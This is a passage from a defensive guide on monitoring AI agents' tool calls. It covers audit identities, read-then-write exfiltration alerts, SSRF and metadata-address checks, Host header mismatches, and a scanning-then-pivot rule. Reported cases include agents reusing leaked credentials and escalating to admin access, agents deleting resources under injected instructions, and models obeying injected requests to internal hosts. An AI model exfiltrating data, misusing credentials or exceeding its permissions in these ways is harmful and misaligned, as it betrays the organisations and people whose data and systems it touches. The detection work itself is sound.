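So the log has to identify both the agent and the person, and one way to do this is to put both in the credential. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that a common token format has a field called `act` for the party acting on someone else's behalf, so the receiving system can log the agent alongside the person who authorised it. With Google Cloud's agent identities, the logs similarly show both names when an agent acts for a user.

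AWS logs can show that a call came through an MCP server. In an example from AWS's documentation, the log entry lists the developer's role, and a field called `invokedBy` lists the MCP server. An analyst can see from this that the developer did not make the call directly, but not which agent did. These entries are available only if a team turns on an extra category of logging. The server is also missing from the log if the agent runs a command in a shell with the developer's credentials, because the call then goes straight to AWS. Companies that run their own MCP servers can add tags that serve the same purpose, but these are only as reliable as the server's code.

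The SIEM may still lose the distinction. trackr.live's *Indirect prompt injection in tool-calling agents*, a practitioner's guide, notes that existing rules are written for a user field that names a person, but agent records put a service account there. It recommends a separate field for the person who started the session. Two names are not enough when agents hand work to each other. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, calls for each entry to show which agent planned the action and which one carried it out.

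When both names are available, the rule should apply the agent's limit even if the person was allowed to make the change. An engineer may be allowed to edit any account in the shop, but that does not make it normal for a reporting agent to do so on the engineer's behalf.

### Whether correct permissions make the alert unnecessary

A sceptic could say that all this effort makes up for sloppy permissions. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

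1. Each agent has its own identity and acts only through it.
2. An agent that should only read has permission only to read.
3. The systems it calls enforce its permissions every time.
4. Therefore, none of its attempts to write will succeed.
5. An attempt that fails does no harm and needs no response.
6. Therefore, an alert on its attempts to write tells the team nothing it needs to know.

The argument is valid, and practitioners tend to accept its conclusion. The trackr.live guide is mostly about detection, but it says that an architecture in which an agent cannot exceed the authority of the person who started the session is worth more than any classifier. *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems* (Vakulov, 2026) describes a supporting case. Someone hid instructions in a proposed code change that Amazon Q, a coding assistant, reviewed as part of its normal work, and the assistant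 then tried to delete cloud resources. This required no stolen credential or infrastructure flaw, because the agent already had more power than a reviewer needs. With narrower permissions, the instructions could not have done that damage.

The premises often fail, however. In Baron's survey, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need, though most of them agreed only "somewhat". *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested whether agents pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. Across eight domains, choosing the more powerful tool was common among mainstream models, and it became more common after a tool failed temporarily. Prompt instructions gave only limited protection after such failures. An agent with an unnecessary write tool may therefore use it even with no attacker involved.

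Setting permissions correctly also takes more work than the second premise suggests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists five levels at which a team has to set limits: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments it may pass, how much data comes back, and what authority it may hand to another agent. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) gives the example of a network policy that lets an agent reach a payments service but does not determine which payments it may make. Tight limits also cause problems, such as refusing legitimate work and interrupting users for approval, so teams are under pressure to loosen them.

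The first premise fails when an agent uses someone else's credential. On 10 July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed writing, and shared them with other agents. Restrictions on the agents' own identities did not limit what those credentials could do. An identity rule at Hugging Face might not have helped, since its logs would show writes from accounts that were allowed to write. If the agent's own tool-call log records which credential each call used, it is a better place to look, because the team can compare that credential with the one it issued. The team can also search for uses of a credential from any address other than its usual host, as Kale suggests.

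Enforcement can fail too. The agents that became administrators of Artifactory in June started with the shared reader credential and exploited a flaw in how the software renewed access tokens. After investigating, OpenAI concluded that no one should assume any single control is fully robust.

The weakest premise may be that failed attempts need no response. If the shop had refused call 7, the email address would be safe, but the comment on product 2 would still be there for the next agent to read, and that agent might have wider permissions. Failed attempts can also come before a successful one. OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through Artifactory on 6 July, about 35 hours before agents got through to the internet. Those attempts were not writes, but the same reasoning applies to refused writes.

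The sceptic's argument still holds for some agents, such as one that has its own short-lived identity, can read only one system, has no shell and cannot reach other credentials. A successful write by that agent is very unlikely, and an occasional refused write may not be worth investigating. An alert on successful writes is worth keeping, because it should almost never fire and would mainly check that the permissions are still correct.

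The argument is also right that permissions should come first, since they can stop a write and an alert only reports it afterwards. If an agent has write access but has only read for months, the team should ask its owner whether it needs that access and remove it if not. Any later attempt to write would then appear in the log as a refused call rather than as a new kind of action.

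## A sensitive read followed by an outbound write

Permissions apply to one call at a time, so they can fail to prevent harm that takes two. In the shop example, the scanner's account had permission to view its own details (call 4) and to post comments (call 5), but call 5 published what call 4 had fetched. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, advises reviewing an agent's capabilities together as well as individually, because an agent that can read sensitive data and send messages outside can leak that data. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step example in which each step passes its own check: an agent reads a credential, packs it into an archive and uploads the archive to an approved host.

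The read-then-write rule raises an alert when four conditions hold:

1. A call returned data with a sensitivity label.
2. A later call was an outbound write, meaning that someone outside the group entitled to the data can read what the call wrote.
3. Both calls belong to the same session.
4. The write came within a set window after the read, such as ten minutes or twenty calls.

Whether a write is outbound depends on the data as well as the destination. An email to a customer is outbound if it contains another customer's address, but not if it contains only the customer's own. Sensitivity labels therefore need to include who may see the data.

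Some products let teams write such rules themselves. Invariant Labs' *Dataflow Rules* documents a rule language in which an arrow between two calls matches their order in an agent's log. One example flags an agent that opens the user's inbox and then emails an address outside the company. That example is unsafe to copy as printed, because its pattern for outside addresses excludes certain letters instead of the company's domain and would miss many outsiders. Comparing each address's whole domain with the company's is safer.

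### Labelling data as sensitive

The simplest way to label a read as sensitive is by the location of the data. Kashyap and colleagues' system, Argus, monitors an agent's programs from within the Linux operating system. It has a list of sensitive paths, including the folders where people usually keep keys and cloud credentials, and teams can add their own. For a web application, a team can add a column for sensitive data to its list of operations. The entry for "view account details" would show that the page contains an API key and that only the account's owner may see it.

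Labelling data by location works less well for mailboxes and shared drives, where one folder holds data about many people. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) instead take labels from existing records, such as an email's sender, a document's access list or a contact database. Their system, FlowSeal, stores each sensitive record with its owner, its category, its text and a list of who may receive it. When the agent reads something, FlowSeal compares the result with these records and marks the ones the agent has seen.

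A team can also search tool-call results for text that looks sensitive, such as strings in the format of an API key. This finds secrets in places nobody thought to label, but it misses data without a recognisable format, such as a diagnosis mentioned in a sentence. If a team labels too much as sensitive, such as every page showing the user's name, nearly every session will meet the first condition.

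### Judging whether a destination is outbound

Whether a write leaves the company's network is a poor test of whether outsiders can see it, since a comment on the company's own site may be public. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page for a restrictive ChatGPT setting, ranks write actions by who can see the result. It advises administrators not to enable a write action, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that a malicious actor cannot see its effects. It rates writes that only trusted people can see as medium risk.

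FlowSeal sorts recipients into trusted, untrusted and unknown. It allows writes to trusted recipients, blocks writes to untrusted ones, and requires a content check for writes to unknown ones. An alert rule can treat unknown recipients as outsiders until someone classifies them.

Some outbound writes do not look like messages. According to MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an agent's tools could also put stolen data in documents, customer-database records, or generated images and videos.

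| Destination | Who may be able to read it | What the log may show |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | Anyone who opens the page | A form submission |
| Public code repository | Anyone | A new issue or proposed change |
| Web address with data in it | Whoever runs the site | A page fetch by GET |
| Shared document or customer record | Everyone with access, including outside partners | An update in a familiar business system |
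| Reply to the user | The user, and sometimes another website | Possibly no tool call |

An agent can send data out through a web address, which is easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, so a site's owner can read any data an agent includes in one. This is true even when the agent is only loading an image. HTTP classes such a request as safe, and a team that doesn't count access log entries as writes would miss it. That exception should apply only to the team's own logs. When an outsider keeps the log, a request containing data the agent chose is an outbound write.

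The reply to the user can also leak data. Many messaging apps preview links by fetching them automatically. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* warns that a link in an agent's message can therefore send data to another website before anyone clicks it. The request comes from the messaging app, so the agent's tool-call log may not show it. The team has to log the agent's replies and check their links to find such leaks.

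### Order alone

A rule that checks only the order of calls does not inspect what the agent wrote, so rewording or encoding the data does not prevent a match. For the same reason, the rule cannot distinguish a leak from an unrelated write that happens to follow a sensitive read.

In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) tested how much this matters by building 400 scenarios. In half of them, untrusted content influenced a later sensitive action, such as sending an email. They compared their own tool, NeuroTaint, with FIDES, an existing system that they describe as treating a path from source to action as strong evidence of influence. FIDES flagged 108 of the 200 scenarios with real influence and 106 of the 200 without it, so its alerts barely distinguished between the two. NeuroTaint flagged 187 of the scenarios with real influence and 16 of those without it.

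The comparison may be unfair to FIDES. It raised no alerts in four of the twenty agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may reflect a poor fit with that software. *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes it as a system for enforcing labels while an agent runs, but the test used it to find influence afterwards. Cai and colleagues also designed the scenarios themselves and tracked untrusted content, not secrets. The exact figures may therefore not apply to data leaks, but the cause of the false alarms does, because agents routinely read one thing and write another.

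### Matching content

Matching means searching the outgoing text for the sensitive data itself. The simplest version searches for an exact substring, such as an API key that an earlier call returned. The log must then contain both the result of the read and the arguments of the write, so the log also becomes a store of secrets.

The team can reduce this problem by storing a hash of each key, which is a short fingerprint computed from the key, instead of the key itself. It can then compare that hash with the hashes of strings in outgoing text. Phone numbers and other guessable values need a hash that also uses a secret, because a thief could otherwise hash every possible number and look for matches. Comparing exact hashes also misses a value if a single character has changed.

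A planted marker is a unique value that has no legitimate reason to appear elsewhere, such as a fake API key in the scanner's test account. Finding it in an outgoing message is strong evidence of a leak. NeuroTaint adds random markers to tool results, and Cai and colleagues report no false positives from this check. But markers were the main evidence in only 15 of the 200 scenarios with real influence. A summary may omit the marker but keep the sensitive facts around it.

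Exact matching misses data that an agent has paraphrased, translated or encoded. It may also miss data split across several calls, because each piece can be too short to recognise. NeuroTaint therefore also makes looser comparisons. One finds the longest sequence that two texts share, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A score of 0.15 or higher normally counts as a match. Another turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how similar the lists are, with a usual threshold of 0.60 out of 1. Comparing meaning was the main method for 85 of the real cases, and NeuroTaint found 75 of them. Looser matching also caused false alarms, most of which involved harmless text on a similar topic or facts the model could have produced without that data.

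### Tracking data flow

Data-flow tracking follows data as it moves between programs and files. Argus marks any program that opens a sensitive file. The mark spreads to files the program writes, programs it starts and programs that receive its data. It lasts for the whole session, even if the data is compressed or encoded. A marked program may send data only to destinations that come from the user's request. If it tries to reach a host that is only on the company's approved list, a second language model judges the attempt.

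Tracking is difficult because the data passes through the agent's own model, and nobody can reliably tell which parts of what the model read shaped a given sentence it wrote. Argus therefore marks the agent and every command it starts after a marked result reaches it, so a harmless comment would carry the same mark as one containing a key. From then on, tracking produces much the same candidates as order alone would without the time limit.

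Argus and FlowSeal both use a second model to sort these cases. FlowSeal's checker receives only the protected records and the proposed text, and answers only SAFE or BLOCKED. Shim and colleagues prove that protected data cannot reach an unauthorised recipient through FlowSeal unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE.

In their tests, at most 3.3% of sensitive items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defences. The tests covered people trying to persuade an agent to share data, but not indirect prompt injection. Argus was tested against injection, and Kashyap and colleagues report that it defended against 74.1% of attacks on average, though data theft was only one of several kinds of attack in the test.

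Any method that starts from a read in the current session has difficulty detecting transfers between sessions. If an agent saves a confidential sales forecast to its memory on Monday and uses it in a report on Thursday, Thursday's session contains no read of the original document. NeuroTaint stores the label with the memory and restores it when the agent retrieves the entry. It still found only 7 of 10 real cases in scenarios built on Mem0, a memory tool, which was its lowest rate for any framework. Detectors that represent a session as a graph can also include these links between sessions.

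| Difficulty | Order alone | Matching content | Tracked data flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Alerts | Misses, unless it compares meaning | Alerts |
| Encoding | Alerts | Usually misses | Alerts |
| Splitting across calls | Alerts | May miss | Alerts |
| Long delay | Misses after the window closes | Works while the team keeps the value or its hash | Works while the mark lasts |
| Transfer between sessions | Misses | Works if the search covers all sessions | Misses, unless memory keeps the label |
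| Harmless coincidence | False alarm | Rarely a false alarm if the match is exact | False alarm, unless a checker clears it |

### The shop example under each method

The order of calls 4 and 5 is enough to raise an alert, because call 4 reads an account page with an API key labeled for the account's owner only, and call 5 posts a comment the public can read. An ordinary product review would have raised the same alert, so the alert deserves only a quick look.

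Substring matching finds the key from call 4 in the text of call 5, and that match justifies an urgent alert. If the key was planted, the text of call 5 is enough to justify the alert, even if call 4 is missing from the log.

Data-flow tracking marks the agent after call 4, and call 5 sends marked content to people who are not entitled to it. Call 7, which changes the account's email address, is also marked but does not publish anything, so a team still needs its rule on account-changing actions to catch it.

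Checking the order of calls can pick out suspicious pairs with little compute, and the team can then prioritize pairs in which the written data matches the data read. An alert should stay open even if the data doesn't match, because the agent may have reworded or encoded it. If the alert is correct, the team has to revoke the key as well as delete the comment, since someone may already have copied the key.

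### A support agent that emails customers

A support agent reads a customer's record and emails the customer an answer. If the rule treats every address outside the company as outbound, it will raise an alert on every ticket. The team could exempt the agent, but the rule would then miss an email that sent the record to a stranger.

A better solution is to bind the recipient to the record's owner:

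```
for each write that someone else can read:
    for each labelled record the agent read earlier in the session:
        entitled = the record's owner and anyone else its label names
        readers  = everyone who can read what this call wrote

        if every reader is entitled:               no alert
        else if the text matches the record:       urgent alert
        else if the read was within the window:    medium alert
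        otherwise:                                 no alert
```

If the agent reads Ana's record and emails only Ana, there is no false alarm, because she is entitled to see the data. Copying anyone else on the email still triggers the alert. FlowSeal likewise always allows writes to the person who owns the data.

The rule should take Ana's address from the customer database as it stood before the session began. Otherwise, an agent could change her address, as in call 7, and then send the record to the new one without triggering an alert. Nylas, which makes software for connecting programs to email, suggests a similar control that takes a reply's recipient from the original email thread instead of letting the model choose, so a hidden instruction can't redirect the reply. This would not help if a stranger started the thread by pretending to be Ana, but comparing the recipient with the record's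 owner would.

The binding works best with a new session for each ticket. If one session covers fifty tickets, the agent will read Ana's record and then email Ben about his own, which looks like a leak. Labels may also need to cover parts of a record, because a customer's record can contain internal notes the customer should not see.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Designers can use the same combination to decide what an agent should be able to do. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against giving one agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Untrusted content lets an attacker direct the agent, private data gives the attacker something to steal, and external communication provides a way to receive it. His example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read issues written by strangers,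 open private repositories, and propose changes that outsiders could see. He doubts that filters can solve the problem, since catching 95% of attacks is not good enough in web security.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a limit on each session. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working on its own should have no more than two of these properties:

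- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes changes of state. The Rule of Two therefore covers call 7 in the shop example, while the trifecta covers only call 5 because it is about data theft.

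The read-then-write alert looks for a sensitive read followed by an outbound write, whether or not the agent has processed untrusted content. PolicyLayer, a security vendor, suggests an alert that does include untrusted content: an agent reads content from a user and then writes somewhere else that the content's author can see. Requiring untrusted content would reduce false alarms, but it would miss an agent that overreached without any hidden instruction. The presence of untrusted content is better used to raise an alert's urgency than as a condition for raising one.

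Which property to remove depends on the job. A web scanner needs A to read strangers' pages and C to test forms, so B is the easiest to remove. If the scanner's throwaway account has no working keys and no access to private systems, call 5 publishes a string nobody can use. A support agent needs customers' messages (A) and their records (B), so the team has to restrict C. In its example of an email assistant, Meta suggests allowing new emails only to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft.

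An agent can also change which properties it has during a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that starts on the open internet without private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. However, memory can undermine the rule, because an agent with only two properties in each session may save private data in one session and send it out in another.

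Meta acknowledges that people may approve warnings without reading them, and that requiring approval works poorly for background tasks. An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an agent with A and C but no access to private data could post spam.

### When prevention can replace the alert

A team doesn't need the alert if software outside the model blocks every outbound route or limits each one to people entitled to the data. Even a manipulated agent then cannot send the data to anyone else. This is practical for an agent that summarises internal documents for one person, or one that emails only the owner of the record it has open.

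Closing the outbound routes can remove useful features, as Lockdown Mode shows. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, browsing uses only cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, but search results may be out of date. The setting also disables agent mode, deep research and file downloads for analysis. Willison considers outbound communication by far the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict without making a system much less useful. That is probably right for someone who mainly asks questions about uploaded documents, but someone who wants an agent to act on websites loses the main reason for using it. Even with Lockdown Mode on, OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot escape, for example through apps that remain enabled.

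Narrower controls have fewer drawbacks. OpenAI lets ChatGPT open an address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already seen that exact address in public, because such an address is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. For any other address, ChatGPT either warns the user or tells the agent to try another site. OpenAI uses this check instead of a list of trusted websites because a trusted site may redirect the agent elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to ignore them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the aim as detecting when information from a conversation is about to reach a third party. In effect, the check is a read-then-write rule that runs before the write. Its drawback is an interruption when the agent needs a new or personal link, such as a parcel-tracking page.

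Controls like these can have gaps. Willison describes a rule that let Anthropic's Claude fetch only web addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned. A researcher found that Claude's fetch tool also accepted links from pages it had already fetched, which reopened a way to send data out. An alert on unusual outbound requests could have been a second check.

Some agents cannot work with a fixed list of recipients. Nylas gives the example of a sales tool that has to email arbitrary people outside the company. A team can keep sensitive records away from such an agent, but its emails will be less personal. If the agent needs those records, the team still needs the alert. Almost every session will contain a sensitive read followed by an email to an outsider, so matching the email's content against the records will be more useful than checking the order of the calls.

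## Requests aimed at internal hosts

Call 6 in the shop example would probably not trigger any of the rules described so far. The scanner sent a request with the Host header admin.internal and the server refused it, so the call changed nothing and sent no data out. The call is still suspicious because it was aimed at an internal host, a machine or service that should be reachable only from inside a private network. A scanner checking a public shop has little reason to contact one.

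### Server-side request forgery

Many companies protect internal services mainly by keeping outsiders off the network. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an outsider gets around this by making a server send a request for them. MDN's reference page *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* gives the example of a site that fetches an image from any address a visitor supplies. If the site doesn't check the address, a visitor can supply one on the company's intranet, and the server will fetch from it.

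An agent's fetch tool creates the same exposure, because anyone who can influence which address the agent chooses can make the tool send requests from wherever it runs. According to the security firm Bishop Fox, researchers found in January 2026 that Microsoft's MarkItDown, an MCP server that converts documents to Markdown, accepted internal addresses without checking them. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examines a similar flaw in another converter, Markdownify.

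How often an agent complies with such a request depends heavily on its model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built a concert website with an assistant that could send GET requests to any address. An administrative service on the same machine accepted requests only from that machine, so the assistant could reach it but outsiders could not. In April 2026 they tried to make seven models probe the machine for running services, read user records and change stored data, making ten attempts at each task. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 never complied, while Llama 3.3 70B always did. Gemini 3 Pro Preview refused to probe for services but made a forbidden change in all ten attempts. The ten attempts took place in one conversation, so an early refusal or success may have influenced later attempts.

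All the changes used GET requests, so a rule based on the HTTP method would have counted them as reads. In one version of the test, the administrative service made the change but returned an empty reply. The researchers could confirm the change only from a server log, because the assistant's answer did not show it.

Listing the permitted addresses in the assistant's instructions was an unreliable defence. The list stopped every direct attempt, but when the request came from a concert review that the assistant had read, Llama 3.3 complied ten times out of ten with the list, compared with six without it.

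### The cloud metadata address

The most important internal address to watch for is 169.254.169.254. On a virtual machine in Amazon's cloud, programs can send requests to this address to learn about the machine they run on. It is a link-local address, which works only over the machine's immediate connection and not across the internet. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that the service there also supplies temporary credentials for any role the machine has. Microsoft's cloud uses the same address for a similar service, and Google's uses the name metadata.google.internal.

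A fetch tool on such a machine can reach the service like any other local program. An outsider who gets the tool to return the credentials can act with the machine's permissions. Any account changes the outsider then makes would appear under the machine's role, so a rule that covers only the agent's own identity would miss them.

BeyondMachines' *SSRF vulnerability in ChatGPT Custom GPTs actions exposes Azure cloud infrastructure* describes how a researcher got a ChatGPT feature for connecting to outside services to follow a redirect from an outside address to the metadata service. The reply contained a valid access token for OpenAI's cloud account. OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and patched it. A log that recorded only the first address would have shown an ordinary request to an outside site.

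Amazon has since made its service harder to misuse. AWS's *Use the Instance Metadata Service to access instance metadata* explains that in version 2 a program must first send a PUT request for a session token, then include the token in every later request. A tool that can send only GET requests cannot get a token. The older version may still be available, so a team has to require version 2. The service then returns a 401 error for any request without a valid token. An agent with a shell on the machine can still request a token, as any local program can.

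AWS also counts each machine's version 1 requests to the instance metadata service, and its activity logs show which version issued a credential. If a machine's own software has moved to version 2, a new version 1 request is worth investigating.

The metadata address is a much stronger sign of trouble in a tool-call log, where the agent makes the request, than in a public website's log, where outsiders do. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) examines 14 days of logs from one small web host. Strangers had repeatedly asked the host to fetch Google's metadata address, in case the site had a function that would do so. Such requests matter little unless the site actually fetched the address.

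### The Host header and other names for a destination

A web server often runs many sites at the same network address. The Host header names the site the client is requesting, so the server can choose the right one. In newer versions of HTTP, a field called `:authority` can replace the Host header.

A request usually names its destination in other places too. When an agent fetches a page from shop.example over an encrypted connection, the destination appears four times:

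- **URL:** the tool's arguments contain the name shop.example.
- **Resolved address:** the domain name system (DNS) translates the name into a numeric IP address, and the tool connects to it.
- **TLS name:** the tool sends the name again in the TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up encryption, so that the server can present the right certificate.
- **Host header:** the encrypted request repeats the name.

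Software normally derives the other host names in a request from the URL, so they match. A mismatch suggests that someone set one of them separately, which is a different signal from the use of an internal name. An agent that openly requests a page from admin.internal uses an internal name, but all the names match. If an agent connects to one public site with a Host header for another, the names differ even though both sites are public.

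The HTTP standard RFC 9110, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), notes that a mismatch between the Host header and the connection can be normal if the request came through a trusted gateway. Otherwise it may be an attempt to bypass security filters, obtain non-public content or corrupt a shared cache. A server that rejects such a request can answer with the code 421, "Misdirected Request", which analysts can search for.

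Some mismatches between the TLS name and the Host header arise when a client reuses a connection to save time. A draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, explains that newer versions of HTTP let a client reuse one encrypted connection for several sites if the server's certificate covers them. The TLS name then belongs to the site the client visited first, while the Host header names a later one. MDN's *421 Misdirected Request* shows that this harmless reuse can produce a 421 error. A rule can ignore mismatches between names on the same certificate, but it should still check whether each name belongs to an internal host, since one certificate may cover both a public shop and its private administration site.

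A request can also contain a full URL in its first line. Servers give this URL priority over the Host header, as RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) notes, so a server log should record both.

### Where each field appears

| Field | Log that may contain it | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| URL and other arguments | The agent's tool-call log | Argument logging is off |
| Redirects | The fetch tool's own log | The tool reports only the final page |
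| Resolved address | DNS log for the lookup, firewall log for the connection | A proxy makes the connection on the tool's behalf |
| TLS name | Firewall or network monitor | The client encrypts it, or the request is unencrypted HTTP and has no handshake |
| Host header | The receiving server's log, or a proxy that decrypts traffic | Encryption hides it from the network, and some server logs omit it |

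The server name in a TLS connection is becoming harder to see. The IETF's *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, a standard from March 2026, calls it perhaps the most sensitive information that the current version of TLS leaves unencrypted, and defines a way to encrypt it. When the name is encrypted, a network monitor sees a stand-in name, often one belonging to the hosting provider. A rule that compared the stand-in with the URL would raise false alarms.

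Network logs generally don't show which agent session a request belongs to, so analysts have to match log entries to tool calls by machine and time. Having the fetch tool log the destination fields is easier, because the tool handles them before encryption. But an agent with a shell can send requests without the fetch tool, so the team still needs the network logs.

Some requests happen outside any tool call. The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification advises login servers to consider server-side request forgery (SSRF) when they fetch documents that describe a client program. These fetches would appear in the login server's log but not in the agent's.

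### The checks

The table lists the main address ranges to look for. The number after each slash is how many leading bits are the same for every address in the range.

| Kind of address | IPv4 | IPv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Loopback, the machine itself | 127.0.0.0/8 | ::1 |
| Private network | 192.168.0.0/16, 172.16.0.0/12 and 10.0.0.0/8 | fc00::/7 |
| Link-local, including 169.254.169.254 | 169.254.0.0/16 | fe80::/10 |

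The shorter list in MCP Security Standard's *URL Validation and SSRF Mitigation* names localhost and several IPv4 addresses and ranges, but no IPv6 ones. A rule built from it would miss fd00:ec2::254, an IPv6 address where AWS also offers its metadata service. That address is in the private range, not the link-local one, so the metadata rule has to list it separately.

The team also needs a list of internal hostnames, because a log may contain a hostname without its IP address. The list should include `localhost`, endings such as `.internal` and `.local`, and any others the company uses for its own services.

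Checks should cover the name in the original URL, every redirect, and the address the tool actually connected to. According to a June 2026 draft on MCP security, also submitted to the IETF, a name can point to a different address by the time the tool connects, and a redirect can send the request elsewhere.

```
for each request the agent makes:
    destinations = URL, redirects, connected addresses,
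                   TLS names, Host headers,
                   and any address inside the arguments
                   that a tool or site might fetch

    if any destination is a metadata address or name:
        urgent alert
    else if any is internal and not approved for this agent:
        medium alert

    if the names for one connection disagree, and neither
       a trusted gateway nor a shared certificate explains it:
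        medium alert
```

The rule compares names one connection at a time because a redirect to another site legitimately changes them. If a field is missing, the result is unknown and shouldn't count as a match.

Searching inside arguments matters because the address a request is sent to can look harmless. The requests that Santander Pelaez found went to an ordinary website, with the metadata address as a parameter. But an agent writing a guide to cloud security may also put that address in a document. The team can record such mentions without raising an alert if no tool or site would try to fetch the address.

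### The checks on call 6

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Metadata address or name | No match in the recorded fields |
| Internal name | Match, because the Host header is admin.internal |
| Internal address | Unknown, because the log does not give the connected address |
| Mismatched names | Depends on the URL, which the log does not give |

The internal name is enough for a medium alert, and the analyst's next step is to find the request's URL. If the URL pointed to shop.example, the scanner sent the public shop a request for an internal site, and the mismatch is a second reason for concern. If the URL pointed to admin.internal, the names match, but the scanner may have reached an internal machine directly, and the team should find out why a scanner for a public shop has that access.

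The 403 doesn't prove that an administration site exists at admin.internal, because the shop's server may return a 403 for every unfamiliar hostname. The log of the server that answered could settle the question.

### Scanners outside the network and agents inside it

An agent that scans a public site from outside should contact internal hosts so rarely that the first such request justifies an alert. The team should run this check on the agent's tool calls, not on all traffic from its machine. If the scanner runs in Amazon's cloud, its supporting software may regularly contact the metadata address to renew credentials, and that traffic would appear in a firewall log but not as a tool call.

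An agent that answers employees' questions from the company wiki and ticket system sends almost every request to an internal host, so an alert on each one would be useless. The team can instead approve the services the agent needs and raise an alert for requests to any others. Rhumb (2026), a software vendor, recommends handling internal requests separately from public web fetching and recording who is calling, which service they want, which credential they use and who reviews the access.

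Approving a whole machine can allow too much. In the test by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, the public website and the administrative service ran on the same machine, so approving the machine would have allowed access to both. The approval list should name the service and, where possible, the operations the agent may perform.

Metadata requests are still suspicious from most internal agents, which don't need them to read a wiki or update a ticket. An agent that manages cloud machines may be an exception. Mismatched names can also still help detect misuse inside the network, if the team accounts for its own gateways.

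Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend having the model ask for a particular event and letting the application build the address, so that the application chooses the destination. They also advise blocking outgoing connections by default and allowing only the ones the agent needs. Where a team can do this, a request to an internal host is refused, but the attempt is still worth logging.

### Authorised tests, service meshes and health checks

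Changing the Host header is a standard part of testing a website. PortSwigger's *HTTP Host header attacks* teaches testers to look for weaknesses this way, and an AI scanner may do the same without any hidden instruction. Fastly's *What are HTTP host header attacks?* notes that testers commonly put a domain they control in the header and watch whether any of the site's systems contact it. In a log, this looks like an unexplained mismatch between the site being tested and an unfamiliar outside domain in the Host header.

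The team can write an exception for these tests that names the scanner, the site, the dates and the test domain. Call 6 would still raise an alert, because admin.internal is not the test domain. If the engineer wanted the scanner to try internal names, the test plan should list them.

A service mesh is software that carries traffic between a company's services through small proxies, often one beside each service. It routinely causes mismatches, because a program may connect to a proxy on its own machine while the Host header names a service elsewhere. The log then shows both a loopback address and a mismatch. The team can treat these proxies as trusted gateways and check the destination in the proxy's log. It should exempt only the proxies' own addresses and ports, because exempting all loopback traffic would also hide requests to an administrative service on the same machine.

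Health checks are automatic requests that test whether a server is working. They often go straight to an IP address, and the Host header may contain that address instead of the site's name, which can fill a server's log with apparent mismatches. Monitoring equipment sends these requests, so they have no matching tool call. Analysts who start from the agent's tool calls and then look up the corresponding server records will rarely see them.

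## Detecting a change of behaviour across a session

The rules described so far check only one call or a pair of calls. The rest of the session can matter most when an agent's job includes changing accounts. A support agent may update customers' email addresses all day, so an alert on every update would be useless. But it normally opens one customer's record and then edits it. If it opens sixty records in a row and then changes the email address in one of them, the earlier reads make the change suspicious.

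### A sequence rule with three states

A program can count the signs of scanning. The agent requests many distinct targets, such as pages, records or hosts. Systems refuse many of its calls because it tries things without knowing whether they will work. Most of the calls they accept only read data. A sequence rule checks for these signs, then for the first account-changing action after them.

The rule is easy to write as a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few states and changes state when certain conditions hold. Here the states are start, scanning and pivot.

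```
state = start

for each tool call in the session:
    if state is scanning, and this call is an
       accepted account-changing action:
        state = pivot
        raise an alert

    if state is start:
        targets  = distinct targets requested so far
        refusals = refused calls so far
        reads    = share of accepted calls that only read

        if reads are at least 80%, and
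           (targets are at least 4 or refusals at least 3):
            state = scanning
```

The table shows the result for the shop example.

| Call | Distinct targets | Refusals | Reads among accepted calls | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, home page | 1 | 0 | 1 of 1 | Start |
| 2, product 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 2 | Start |
| 3, product 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 | Start |
| 4, account details | 4 | 0 | 4 of 4 | Scanning |
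| 5, public comment | 5 | 0 | 4 of 5 | Scanning |
| 6, admin.internal | 6 | 1 | 4 of 5 | Scanning |
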